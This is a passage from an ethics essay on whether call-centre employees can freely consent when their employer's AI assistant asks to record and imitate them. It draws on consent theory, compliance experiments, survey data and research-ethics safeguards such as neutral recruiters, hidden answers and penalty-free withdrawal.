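If the manager counts recordings, the developer may have to record her to protect her, but it doesn't have to train a model on the recordings. Like Enoch's bystander with the money, it can hold them and delete them when the threat has passed. Millum suggests something similar for the Nigerian study. If a husband insists that his wife take part, the researchers could take no blood but still give her the usual payment and a plaster to cover the spot where the needle would have gone in.

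The developer may also be able to end the threat, much as the tattooist could with a phone call. It has a contract with the employer and can refuse to accept data from staff whose manager has threatened them. Kiener leaves open how much a recipient must give up to help, but it seems reasonable to expect the developer to give up one customer's recordings.

A developer can also stop being a third party. If it pays the employer for each person who signs up, knowing how managers get those sign-ups, or gives managers a ranking of teams by acceptance rate for pressuring reluctant staff, it is working with the employer and its position is no better than the employer's.

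Even if the developer has valid consent, the employer may still have wronged the agent. *Vaccine mandates impair voluntariness, even if consent-receivers do not* makes this point about medicine. A patient's consent to the physician may still be valid when a state or employer pressures her to give it. That may reassure healthcare workers, but it doesn't show that the mandate was permissible. The developer deserves less sympathy than the physician, because the physician is giving the patient something that might protect her health.

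### Nobody presses and the employee is afraid

Theories of third-party coercion require a coercer, so several of them hardly cover an employee who is afraid even though nobody has threatened her. Her fear may still have a basis. Niezna and Davidov (2025), in *Consent in Contracts of Employment*, quote the labour lawyers Mark Freedland and Simon Deakin, who write that "there is necessarily a degree of coercion within every employment relationship".

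Dougherty's Subjective Principle gives the clearest answer. Under this principle, consent is invalid if a person gives it to avoid an illegitimate penalty, whether or not anyone would have imposed the penalty.

Enoch's account, with some extension, supports the same conclusion. The employee has a right against her employer to refuse without penalty, so the question is whether she agreed to the imitation rather than to a safe refusal. In a footnote, Enoch credits Nathan Howard with suggesting that nobody can agree to one option rather than another without knowing the relevant facts about both. An employee who doesn't know that she can refuse safely has therefore not chosen the imitation over a safe refusal, even if her employer would never have punished her.

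On Gerver's account, when an employee wrongly fears that refusing is unsafe, the validity of her consent depends on what her employer owes her. If the employer only has to make refusing safe, it has done so and her consent is valid. If it also owes her good reason to believe that refusing is safe, her consent is invalid. The second reading is more plausible at work, because an option she is afraid to use is of little use to her, and the employer is usually the only party that can show her the fear is mistaken.

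An employer can fairly say that it isn't responsible for some of the worries its staff bring to work. Enoch says that sweatshop workers may validly consent to having their jobs over being unemployed, though they have never consented to having them over living in a fairer economy. How far a customer can rely on their consent depends partly on whether the customer owes them a better system, and the more closely someone works with the system, the less they can use it as an excuse. By the same reasoning, an employer can treat a recession as outside its responsibility when it relies on staff consent, but not a scoring system that it runs itself and that staff can't check.

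### The defence that the assistant threatened nobody

A company accused of pressuring its staff might defend itself by citing the consent screen, on which the assistant asked politely, described the project accurately and gave Decline as much space as Accept.

A case from Enoch shows what is wrong with this defence. A man gets a text message saying that a thug will beat him up unless he pays "that anonymous guy standing over there", and he agrees to pay the stranger. He has agreed to the same thing whoever the stranger is, but if the stranger is the thug, the thug has no right to the money, however polite he is. An employee who presses Accept has likewise agreed to let whoever is behind the assistant copy her calls. If that is the company whose manager threatened her, the company can't justify relying on her consent by pointing out that the threat and the request reached her separately.

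Treating the assistant as a separate party that receives consent in its own right would still fail as a defence in many cases, because a recipient can lack valid consent without threatening anyone. The person who received the banking password had never met its owner, but the video ruled out logging in. An assistant that can read a manager's messages may have evidence nearly as good, such as a note saying that anyone who declines will be taken off the day shift. The company has the same evidence even if it kept the assistant from seeing it.

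The defence of having threatened nobody is strongest for a developer that supplies the software and receives none of the recordings. It isn't relying on the employee's consent to use her voice, so it doesn't need that consent to be valid. It may still deserve criticism for building a tool that shows managers which employees refused. A developer that receives recordings can also say it threatened nobody, but on Kiener's account it must also show that it did not exploit the employer's threat, and that it neither knew nor should have known of a threat it could easily have helped her escape.

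## Measuring how much a yes reveals

The tests above mostly depend on why an employee accepted, but the company's records show only that she did. Her yes is good evidence that she was willing if few unwilling people would have said yes, and very weak evidence if nearly all of them would have. Experiments suggest that people badly underestimate how often others say yes when they would rather refuse.

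### The phone experiments

American police conduct most of their warrantless searches by asking for consent, and judges may later have to decide whether the person felt free to refuse. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested how well outsiders can judge this. They randomly divided 203 students in a laboratory into two groups. An experimenter asked the 103 "experiencers" to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". The 100 "forecasters" read the same request in a questionnaire and predicted what they would do. The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes, and most of the phones held personal messages, photos and banking apps.

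Of the 103 experiencers, 100 handed over their phones. More than half did so without hesitating, and only two voiced any unease or objection. About 28% of the forecasters said they would comply, and 14% said a reasonable person would. Both groups also rated how free, comfortable, pressured and awkward they felt or would feel, and how easy it was to refuse. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more freedom, the experiencers averaged 3.28 and the forecasters 4.14.

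The same error appears outside the laboratory. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns asked people online to guess what share had agreed, offering a small bonus for accuracy, and the average guess was about 65%.

In a second study, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment or participation. Among those asked in person, 83.0% complied after this warning and 90.4% complied without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The students understood the warning. Afterwards, 81% of those who received it said they could have refused without penalty, compared with 30% of the others. But among those asked in person, the warned students did not report feeling significantly freer than the unwarned ones. Sommers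 and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they lack information. Refusing a direct request implies that something is wrong with the request or the person making it, which is embarrassing for both sides.

The warning may still have had some effect. The comparison involved only 105 people, and its results are consistent with anything from a slight rise in compliance to a fall of about 20 percentage points.

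Later experiments produced similar results. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked some people to let an experimenter read the search history on their phones, and asked others to predict whether they would agree. Of the forecasters, 27% said they would allow it, but 92% of those who were actually asked did. The gap also appeared when the experimenter asked to search people's bags, and in a more representative sample whose members could earn money for accurate predictions. Greco (2024), in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*, reports that about 95% complied in one of these experiments. Forecasters guessed 44% on average, and people who had just faced the request guessed 67%.

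People who ask for consent may also misjudge it. *New article in OBHDP (February 5th, 2025)*, from a management journal's newsletter, summarises four studies by Rachel Schlund and Vanessa Bohns in which people who sought consent, as employers do, consistently overestimated how informed the people giving it felt. A manager whose whole team has accepted should therefore not rely on his own impression of how they felt about it.

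The experiments don't prove that the students' consent was invalid. Dougherty's Subjective Principle gives little reason to think it was, because most students who heard the warning knew there would be no penalty. Awkwardness is a much weaker reason to doubt consent than fear is. Some students may not have minded giving up their phones. Sommers and Bohns cannot rule this out but think it unlikely, partly because 17 students in the second study gave up their phones and then said that a reasonable person would have refused. The experiments show that almost everyone may agree to something most people expect to refuse, even when nobody has threatened them.

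### A screen instead of a stranger

A company can't assume that 97% of its staff would accept its own request. The students had a person in front of them waiting for the phone, whereas the call-centre employee reads a message and can press Decline without facing anyone. In earlier studies by Bohns and colleagues, people agreed less often to requests made by email or flyer than to requests made in person. The students also got their phones back within seconds and could trust a university not to do anything terrible with them. An employee might refuse because the imitation of her could last for years.

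Other differences would make refusing harder at work. The experimenter was a stranger with no control over the students' pay, so nearly all the pressure was social. The employee must keep working for the company that asked, and she has reason to fear for her scores. This fear may or may not outweigh the loss of face-to-face pressure, and the answer probably varies between workplaces.

Studies of robots give some idea of how people respond to requests from a machine, and *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews several. In an experiment by Cormier and colleagues, participants doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot ran the session than when a human did. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. Agrawal and Williams found that people obeyed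 a robot security guard more often if they saw it as more human-like, but several other studies found that a human-like appearance made no significant difference.

People may also reveal more to a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, an on-screen character interviewed people about themselves. Some believed a computer was controlling the character, and others believed a person was. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal things, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose them.

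On balance, these experiments suggest that people refuse a machine and confide in it more readily than they would a person, presumably because they care less what it thinks of them. Employees may not treat an assistant that works for their employer the same way. In another experiment in the 2025 review, participants worked with both a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more. An employee who remembers that her manager can see her answer may find it as hard to press Decline as to say no to him, while one who forgets may tell the assistant things she would never tell him.

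### Fifteen people and an imagined app

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people from 10 organisations about a request much like the one in the call centre. The request involved a fictional app called Amellio, which collects data from a worker's computer and a wearable sensor and tells her about her wellbeing. Nobody has to use it, but managers encourage it. The researchers held six focus groups of about 90 minutes, one of which became a single interview because of a scheduling problem.

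One obstacle participants described was the employer's power over people's income and, in the United States, their health insurance. Several thought workers might agree because they did not want to disappoint a manager or damage the relationship. Others feared losing their jobs. One participant felt that the consent screen presented yes as the expected answer.

The researchers also proposed a meeting in which workers could raise concerns with their manager and one of the app's developers. A participant with experience of union organising said this would be like "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another, who is autistic, would not mention some concerns because explaining them would mean revealing the diagnosis. A company that hears no objections may therefore be missing those of workers who would have to reveal too much about themselves to object.

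Other obstacles were technical. Participants could not tell what an employer might infer from seemingly harmless data, or whether the employer could see who had opened the app. One pointed out that services tend to ask for consent at the start and then make that consent hard to find and revise. Participants who had built AI systems doubted that such an app could always work if a user withheld one kind of data.

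Not everyone thought encouragement was coercive. One participant saw no problem if the company offered the app to all employees, and would have objected only if it had singled people out. But offering it to everyone would do little to reassure the call-centre employee if she suspects her manager will check who declined.

A sample this small can identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. The researchers recruited through email lists and direct messages, and many participants worked in research, design or software. Some knew far more about data collection than a typical call-centre agent, and may have been more suspicious of it. Like the forecasters in the phone experiments, they were also predicting how they would respond to a request they didn't actually face. Someone who explains in a focus group why she would refuse Amellio might well accept it if her own manager asked. The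 app at least promised its users something, so a request to copy an employee's way of working could meet more resistance.

### What surveys of monitored workers add

Large surveys show how many workers are monitored, but provide less evidence of whether those workers agreed to it. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) brings together several American surveys. In one of them, the American Job Quality Survey of early 2025, which covered 18,429 adults, about 42% of employees said their employer used technology to monitor their performance at least a little, and another 17% were not sure. People who don't know whether they are monitored can hardly have given informed consent to it.

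Hertel-Fernandez also surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, such as a duty to notify workers. Close to half did not know enough about their contract to say. Most felt they had no meaningful input into how their employer used technology, so even unionized workers may see a request for consent as a formality.

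In a survey of more than 70,000 workers across all EU member states in 2024 and 2025, 37% said their employer tracked their working hours, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*.

Other surveys offer more direct evidence of what a yes means. In the California Work and Health Survey, the California Labor Lab found that about a quarter of workers agreed at least somewhat that they feared losing their job over their work pace or breaks. These workers may well also fear refusing a request. Fortune (2024) reports a survey of 1,000 office workers by Qualtrics, which sells tools for measuring employees' experience. Asked whether they would voluntarily share work messages and emails to help their company find and fix problems for staff, 43% said "probably yes" or "definitely yes". This roughly indicates how many people might be willing before any employer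 presses them, but the stated purpose was to benefit workers, and Qualtrics has an interest in the answer.

### What a yes is worth

Suppose an employee counts as willing if she would accept even if she were sure that nobody would penalise her for refusing. Let *w* be the share of staff who are willing, and *u* the share of unwilling staff who accept anyway. If every willing employee accepts, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who accepted is willing:

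*w* ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *u*)

The top of the fraction is the willing people who accept, and the bottom is everyone who accepts.

Suppose that half of a company's 200 employees are willing, and that all of them accept, along with 95% of the unwilling. The company gets 100 yeses from willing employees and 95 from unwilling ones, so a yes raises the chance that an employee is willing from 50% to only about 51%. If 20% of the unwilling accept instead, only 20 yeses come from unwilling employees, and a yes raises the chance to about 83%.

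The table shows the same calculation for other levels of pressure and for a less popular request that only a fifth of staff are willing to accept.

| Share of unwilling staff who accept | Chance that a yes is willing, if half of staff are | Chance that a yes is willing, if a fifth of staff are |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 21% |
| 80% | 56% | 24% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% |

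Even moderate pressure makes a yes to an unpopular request poor evidence that the person wanted to agree. If only a fifth of agents want the company to imitate them, and a fifth of the rest give in to pressure, nearly half of the yeses come from agents who did not want to agree.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many people are willing. If half the staff are willing and 95% of the rest give in, 97.5% accept, which a manager might report as overwhelming support. The rate would be the same if 97.5% were willing and everyone else felt free to refuse and did. A refusal is more informative, because under these assumptions only unwilling people refuse. In practice, a few willing people will also refuse, perhaps because they press the wrong button or their colleagues disapprove of the project.

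The first phone experiment may have come close to the high-pressure case. If the forecasters' predictions match the share of students who were really willing, about 96% of the unwilling students handed over their phones, and a student's yes raised the chance that they were willing only from 27.6% to 28.4%. But predictions may be a poor measure of willingness, since some people who expect to mind a request find that they don't. Sommers and Bohns say their design cannot show which group's answers reflect what people truly want.

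### Auditing the answers

To judge how many of the staff who said yes were willing, a company needs an estimate of willingness that doesn't come from the consent screen. The simplest way to get one is to have an outside body, such as a union or a university, ask the same staff anonymously whether they would accept if nobody at the company could find out or penalise them. The survey should describe the action in the same words the assistant used. If many more people accept under their own names than anonymously, some of them are probably giving in to pressure. The survey should also ask people who accepted unwillingly why they did so, since fear of a lower score is a more serious problem than feeling awkward about refusing.

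Anonymous answers can mislead in either direction. Employees who doubt that the survey is anonymous will give the answer they think the company wants, which hides the pressure. They have reason to doubt it if the survey asks for their team, age and job title, because these may be enough to identify them. Others may say no to protest about pay or layoffs, because an anonymous no carries no risk. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) studied how workers resist surveillance, using Reddit posts that the researchers paraphrased to protect the workers' anonymity. Such posts can include objections that an employer would never hear, but people who write about surveillance online probably dislike it more than most.

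Randomised response can help when staff doubt that a survey is anonymous. Each employee privately tosses a coin, reports "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A reported yes therefore doesn't prove that the employee is willing. If 70% report yes, about 50 percentage points come from employees who tossed heads. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of staff are willing. The coin adds random error, so the method needs more respondents than an ordinary survey, and it fails if people ignore the instructions.

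The company can also track refusals and withdrawals by team. If one manager's team never refuses while similar teams often do, or if several people withdraw soon after that manager leaves, the company should look into what the manager told them. But small teams often have no refusals by chance. If 10% of staff refuse overall, a team of 12 has a 28% chance of having none. Withdrawals may be low only because people can't find the button or think it is too late. And if managers learn that the company is counting refusals, they may get a few people to refuse.

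Psychiatry offers a more direct way of measuring pressure. The MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale, developed in the 1990s, has five statements about coming into hospital, covering such things as whether it was the patient's own idea and whether the patient had much control over it. The score rises with each answer that denies choice or control. The research found that legal status was only a rough guide to whether patients felt coerced, since some voluntary patients did and some involuntary patients did not. Likewise, an employee who is shown a Decline button may not feel able to use it.

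Drug courts, which supervise treatment for people charged with drug-related offences, have a similar problem when researchers recruit their clients. In 2010 Karen Dugosh and colleagues published the Coercion Assessment Scale for use in such studies. It covers pressures such as the worry that refusing to join a study would look bad to one's case manager. An employee might have a similar fear, so a company could adapt the scale by asking whether she thought declining would look bad to her manager, and could add the five ratings from the phone experiments. Someone would have to test the adapted questions before relying on the scores, because a scale that works in a hospital may not work in a call centre.

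These scales measure how people feel, which does not always indicate whether their consent is valid. An employee may feel pressured by her own wish to help a colleague, which is no reason to reject her consent. Another may feel calm because she wrongly believes the company is entitled to dismiss her for refusing. Nobody knows at what score consent becomes invalid, as Sommers and Bohns acknowledge about their own scale.

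Courtesy can also improve the scores without making refusal any safer. The hospital research found that patients felt less coerced when staff listened to them and treated them fairly. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, tested the phone request. In the larger of their two main studies, participants who were given a phrase for refusing felt somewhat freer than those told only that they could refuse (4.83 against 4.51 on a 7-point scale). But 78% of them complied, not significantly fewer than the 83% in the other group. A company that measured only how free people felt might conclude that it had solved the problem when nearly as many unwilling people were still saying yes.

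### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A call centre has 400 agents in ten teams of 40, and its AI assistant asks all of them for permission to build imitations of how they handle customers. Of the 400, 368 (92%) accept. A university then surveys the agents anonymously, and 180 of the 300 who reply (60%) say they would accept if nobody could penalise them for refusing.

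If the other 100 agents feel the same way, 240 of the 400 are willing. If all of them accepted, the other 128 yeses came from unwilling agents. So 80% of the unwilling agents accepted, and a yes has only a 65% chance of coming from a willing one. The company cannot tell from the audit which yeses came from willing agents.

The agents who did not reply could change this result considerably. The share of yeses that come from willing agents is 76% if all 100 of them are willing and 49% if none are. Even in the best case, the company would be copying 88 agents against their wishes.

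One team had no refusals, but the company should not accuse its manager on this evidence alone. If each agent refused at the company's average rate of 8%, a particular team of 40 would have only about a 4% chance of having no refusals, but there would be roughly a 30% chance that at least one of the ten teams had none.

The other measures strengthen the case. In the anonymous survey, agents on that team rated how free they felt to refuse at 2.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 elsewhere. When the manager moved to another office, 11 of his 40 agents withdrew within a month, compared with 6 of the 328 who had accepted in other teams. His successor might have persuaded them to withdraw, so the company should ask the agents, through someone outside their line of management, what each manager said. It should also stop using that team's calls while it finds out.

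Suppose the company then removes the agents' reasons to fear refusing, using safeguards like those that protect research subjects, and asks everyone again, and 264 accept. If 240 agents are still willing and all of them accept, only 24 of the 160 unwilling agents have given in, and a yes now has a 91% chance of coming from someone willing. The acceptance rate has fallen from 92% to 66%, and a manager with a sign-up target would have to report that as a failure.

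## Making refusal safe with the rules that protect research subjects

The easiest volunteers for researchers to recruit are often people who depend on them. Professors can recruit their own students, doctors their patients and laboratories their junior staff. Soldiers and prisoners are also convenient because they live together in large numbers and are used to following orders. A company that wants to copy how its call-centre agents work has similarly easy access to them, because it already stores their calls and pays their wages.

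Research ethics dealt with pressured consent decades before AI assistants existed, in response to serious abuses. A US national commission described some of these abuses in the 1979 Belmont Report (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor hospital patients bore most of the burdens of medical research, while private patients got most of the improved care. In the Tuskegee study, researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor black men in rural Alabama and kept effective treatment from them long after it was generally available. The commission warned against choosing dependent people as research subjects just because they are at hand or easy to manipulate.

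### Coercion and undue influence

The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm made intentionally to get someone to comply. It defines undue influence as the offer of an excessive or improper reward "or other overture" for the same purpose. A manager who says that anyone who declines will lose the day shift is coercing the team. A manager who offers a month's extra pay to an employee who is behind on her rent may be unduly influencing her, because a reward that is acceptable for most people can be undue for someone especially vulnerable.

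Under this definition, the call-centre manager who "encouraged" everyone to accept did not coerce anyone, because he made no overt threat. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the health department that oversees these rules, uses a wider definition. Its *Informed Consent FAQs* count implicit threats as coercion, but only if they are intentional. According to Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2025), coercion need not be intentional.

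Canada's national policy, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, treats coercion as an extreme form of undue influence and judges the effect of a power relationship from the perspective of the person being recruited. Using that person's perspective suits a deployer, which can rarely establish what each manager meant. It also fits Dougherty's view that an employee's own fear can invalidate her consent.

Guidance on research ethics is more cautious about large payments than the sofa example suggests. OHRP used to advise against paying people so much that they accepted risks they would otherwise refuse. It has since deleted that advice and now says that compensation for risk may be an acceptable motive for taking part. It still worries that a high payment could stop people from examining the risks properly. Someone who sells a sofa for £1 million knows exactly what she is giving up, but an agent who needs £1,000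 by Friday may not think hard about an imitation that could take her job in two years. Her employer can reduce this danger without paying her less, by explaining the risk plainly and giving her time to get advice.

### What the rules require

The Common Rule, the main American regulation, covers most research on people that the federal government funds or conducts. It allows researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that give people enough chance to discuss and consider the request, and that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". Iowa State University's *Vulnerable Populations* (2023) explains that researchers must add safeguards if their subjects are likely to be vulnerable to such pressure. A committee called an institutional review board checks the safeguards before the study starts.

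The regulation's examples of vulnerable people include children and prisoners but not employees or students. OHRP and Iowa State extend the concern to both groups. *Consent Process Best Practices for Special Populations to Reduce Perceived Pressure* (2021), from ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, explains why a fixed list would not work. A student may be vulnerable when her own professor recruits her, but not when she joins a study unrelated to her education. Likewise, a call-centre agent may be able to refuse a stranger's request for her recordings but be vulnerable when her employer makes the same request.

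Researchers must also tell people that taking part is voluntary and that they will not lose any benefit they are entitled to if they refuse. The phone experiments suggest that such a notice changes little by itself. The rules that govern what happens after someone refuses are more useful to a deployer.

OHRP says an employee's choice may not be free if she merely believes it could affect her evaluation or promotion. *Employees as Research Participants* argues that her decision to join, refuse or withdraw should not affect hiring, promotion, performance evaluation or other benefits. This rules out favours as well as punishments. If a manager gives the next team-leader job to someone because she accepted, those who refused have lost a fair chance at it.

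OHRP also discusses pools of students who sign up to hear about future studies. Signing up is not consent to any particular study, because the students do not yet know what that study will involve. By the same reasoning, an employee who signs a contract that mentions "AI training" has not agreed to every AI project her employer later thinks of.

The rules for prisoners, in Subpart C of the health department's regulations, are the strictest. Parole boards may not consider a prisoner's participation, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance. Under the text in Saint Louis University's *Subpart C*, the advantages of taking part may not be so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. The risks must also be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept.

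An employer could apply that last requirement by making the same offer to phone agents who work elsewhere. If none of them would let their phone manner be imitated in exchange for a day's leave, employees who accept are probably responding to something other than the leave.

### A recruiter with no power over the person

Under US Defense Department Instruction 3216.02, superiors may not influence a subordinate's decision about joining a study or be present when researchers recruit her or take her consent. If superiors want to join the study, researchers recruit them separately. According to Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, the department last changed the instruction in July 2025.

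The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, contains a similar rule for doctors. Its 2024 version requires a suitably qualified person from outside the relationship to seek consent from anyone who depends on the researcher. In its 2016 guidelines, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) also recommends a neutral third party, but recognises that a patient's own doctor may be the best person to explain a study. In that case the doctor must disclose the double role, and the ethics committee must consider whether the patient should sign in front of a neutral witness.

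An employer's AI assistant works for the employer and may also help to rate the agent's calls, so it is not a neutral recruiter. It would be better for a union or university to run the request on its own system and send the employer's software only the instructions it needs. The manager should not raise the subject with staff, so even the word "encouraged" would break the rule. If only the team leader understands the project well enough to explain it, the employer can use the CIOMS compromise, in which she explains it and someone else takes the answers.

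Using an outside body costs money, and staff may wait longer for answers to their questions. The arrangement also fails if managers have sign-up targets, because they will find ways to mention the request. Even with a neutral recruiter, employees will know who wants the data, and an independent logo on the screen could mislead them if the employer still sees their answers.

### Answers that superiors cannot see

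Keeping superiors out of the room when people are asked for consent does little good if those superiors can later see who refused. A deployer should therefore store the answers where managers and their administrators cannot access them, and log every time anyone opens them. European law requires the employer to be able to prove consent, but an outside body can hold the records and show them to a regulator.

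Visible consequences can still reveal a refusal. If the company builds imitations of nine agents in a team of 12, the manager knows that the other three refused. The company can blur this by randomly leaving out some people who accepted. If it leaves out three of the nine, six agents have no imitation and only half of them refused. The company then gives up a third of the imitations it had permission to build. That loss is substantial but may be bearable if the company needs varied examples more than a large number of them.

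This hardly works in a team of three. If one agent refuses and the company leaves out one of the others, the manager has only two people to suspect and probably remembers which of them complained about the project. Team totals can also reveal who refused. If all three refuse, the total exposes everyone, and a manager who knows the total for the whole office can work out this team's total by subtracting the other teams' figures. The company should either choose participants from a much larger group, so that most people have no imitation whatever they answered, or not ask a team this small.

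A manager can also ask a worker to show him the consent screen. Voting has the same problem, because a voter who can prove how she voted can be forced to do so. Estonia lets online voters vote again and counts only the last vote, so someone who voted under pressure can replace that vote later. A worker who can privately change her answer at any time has similar protection. She can show her manager "Accepted" at noon and decline at one o'clock. This works only if the system doesn't notify anyone and the change has no effect that the manager can notice.

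Hiding who refused also stops managers from apologising for a misunderstanding, fixing a problem that several people noticed or making sure that someone who refused has the time she needs. The outside body can pass on objections in general terms, as long as the details do not identify anyone.

### An alternative of equal value

OHRP gives the example of an investigator who offers psychology students extra credit for joining a study. If this is the only way to earn the credit, she is unduly influencing them. She can reduce the influence by offering another task that takes comparable time and effort. The Government of Canada requires a comparable alternative for students who do not want to earn course credit by taking part in research.

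A person who refuses the AI should still be able to get the work, lesson or service in another way that is just as good. If the AI takes two minutes and the alternative takes three weeks, the alternative is mainly a punishment for refusing.

Suppose an agent takes 40 calls in an eight-hour day, and the assistant writes all her notes from recordings. She refuses to be recorded and types the notes herself, which adds three minutes to each call. Each call now takes 15 minutes instead of 12, so she can handle only 32 a day. If the company keeps her target at 40, she will miss it every day and her pay may fall. If it lowers the target to 32, it must accept eight fewer calls a day so that she can refuse. The company could often avoid this loss by separating the two uses of the recordings, so that the assistant still writes her notes but she is left out of the imitation, which was the part she objected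 to.

OHRP's advice is harder to apply to a reward for accepting. Students give researchers their time, so a task of similar length is a fair alternative. An agent who accepts the imitation may spend ten seconds pressing a button, but she gives up control over her manner and perhaps her voice, and no task is comparable to that. If the company offers a day's leave, it could let everyone earn the day in some other way, but those who refused the imitation would then have to do real work for it. Giving the leave to everyone would remove the pressure, but also most of the company's reason for offering it.

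### Time to decide

Researchers can easily meet or neglect the Common Rule's requirement to give people sufficient opportunity to consider whether to take part. OHRP suggests that review boards ask whether people might feel pressured to act quickly, or discouraged from seeking advice. The Government of Canada says the time needed depends on how serious and likely the harms are, how complicated the information is, and where the person receives it.

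A message that appears between two calls does badly by all of these standards. The call-center agent has a customer waiting, and accepting is often the quickest way to dismiss the message. The assistant should make the request during paid time when she isn't taking calls, and leave it open for perhaps two weeks so that she can read it at home or show it to her union. A request to use one photograph in a staff newsletter might need only a day.

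Waiting delays the project and can itself create pressure. If the assistant asks again every workday morning, a person will be asked ten times in a two-week waiting period. Colleagues may also use the time to persuade each other. OHRP mentions students who feel pressure to join a study because everyone else in the class is joining, and a counter showing that 80% of the office has accepted would have the same effect.

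### An independent advocate

People who are afraid of an institution may want help from someone who does not work for it. According to Columbia University's *Subpart C*, review boards that consider prison research must include at least one prisoner or qualified prisoner representative, and most of the other members must have no association with the prison. When a military study with more than minimal risk recruits soldiers in groups, the Defense Department requires an ombudsperson with no connection to the research. The ombudsperson attends the recruitment session and checks that recruiters explain the study accurately and stress that it is voluntary.

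The prisoner representative can change a study before anyone is asked to join it, whereas the ombudsperson can only correct problems while people are being asked. A call centre should have both kinds of advocate. An agent chosen by her colleagues could review the request before it goes out, and might notice, for example, that the proposed alternative is impossible on a busy Monday. An adviser from outside the company could then answer workers' questions privately while they decide.

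The company would have to pay the adviser, but could not have the power to dismiss her for giving unwelcome advice. A chatbot would be cheaper, but it is a poor substitute if the employer runs it and can read the conversations. An agent who asks it "What happens if I say no?" reveals to the company that she is considering refusing. Advocates can also be wrong about what people want. A union representative who opposes all AI might discourage an agent who would have been glad to take part, so an adviser should help the agent make her own decision.

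### Withdrawal without loss

Under the Government of Canada's policy, people can leave a study at any time without giving a reason and can ask researchers to withdraw their data. Someone who leaves early still gets the full payment if researchers offered a lump sum, or the share earned so far if they pay in stages. The US Office for Human Research Protections recommends paying in stages for long studies, because a single payment at the end gives people a reason to stay when they want to leave.

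An employer could follow this by paying an agent £40 for each month that it uses her imitation. If she withdraws after five months, she keeps £200 and loses only future payments. If the employer instead offered a £480 bonus at the end of the year, she would lose all of it by withdrawing in the eleventh month.

She also needs her withdrawal to have an effect. If the company made an imitation of her, it can delete it, but removing her calls from a model trained on many people's calls is much harder. The Canadian policy accepts that researchers sometimes cannot remove data, such as data they have anonymized and pooled. Researchers who choose a method that prevents removal must justify it to the ethics board and warn people before they consent. A deployer should do the same, and should not choose such a method merely because it is slightly cheaper.

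Withdrawal rights are weakest once the imitation has left the company. If the developer has a copy, or a buyer has merged it into another product, the agent's employer may be unable to get it back. The company should therefore agree with every recipient on how deletion will work before it asks for her consent. It also has to plan for several people withdrawing at once, since a call centre that depends on an imitation to answer half its calls will be tempted to talk the imitated agent out of withdrawing.

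### Whether people still feel pressed

There is less evidence on these safeguards than their long history would suggest, and much of it measures how people feel after they have agreed. Some comes from the trial in which medical students said they had felt free to decline a study of their own course. Across seven schools, 995 students (73% of those eligible) agreed to join, but only 207 of them, about a fifth, completed all of the study's measures.

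More than a quarter of the students did not join, compared with 3% who kept their phones in the first phone experiment, and most of those who joined evidently felt able to stop. This is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group recruited by the course director, so it can't show how much the separate recruiter helped. Some students may just have ignored the invitation, and others may have dropped out only because they were busy.

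Research with prisoners gives more reason for concern. David Moser and colleagues (2004) compared 30 prisoners who had mental illnesses with 30 healthy people outside prison, using a hypothetical drug trial. All but one of the prisoners had adequate capacity to consent. The prisoners' reasons for taking part in research included helping society, relieving boredom, meeting someone new and appearing cooperative in the hope of better treatment. Requiring parole boards to ignore participation does not remove this hope, because guards and other staff can still do prisoners smaller favours. An employee could similarly hope that agreeing would get her better shifts or holidays, even if her employer has promised to ignore her answer in performance reviews.

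Research with drug-court clients provides the most direct test of one safeguard, an intermediary in the consent process. When Dugosh and colleagues developed their scale in 2010, they found that a substantial number of clients felt coerced into joining a study. The following year, David Festinger, Dugosh and other colleagues reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned 84 clients to either the usual consent process or the same process with an intermediary, who first met each client alone to discuss any remaining concerns. Clients who had an intermediary were less likely to think that taking part would influence how court and treatment staff saw them.

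The result is preliminary and based on only 84 people. But it concerns the fear that matters most in a call centre, that someone with power will think worse of a person for refusing. It also suggests that a private conversation can help in a way that a printed assurance cannot. Comparable figures for soldiers are harder to find.

An employer can supplement these studies with its own test. A company with many teams could assign an adviser to a randomly chosen half of them. The university that runs its anonymous survey could then check whether the gap between named and anonymous answers is smaller in those teams than in the others.

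### The objection that safeguards patronise people

Rules that protect vulnerable people can also leave them worse off. A review board may decide that a study with employees is too much trouble, so willing employees lose the payment or the chance to help. The Belmont Report recognised this dilemma in the case of prisoners, since respect for them seems to require both letting them volunteer and protecting them from pressure to do so. The current Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them. CIOMS warns against labelling whole classes of people as vulnerable.

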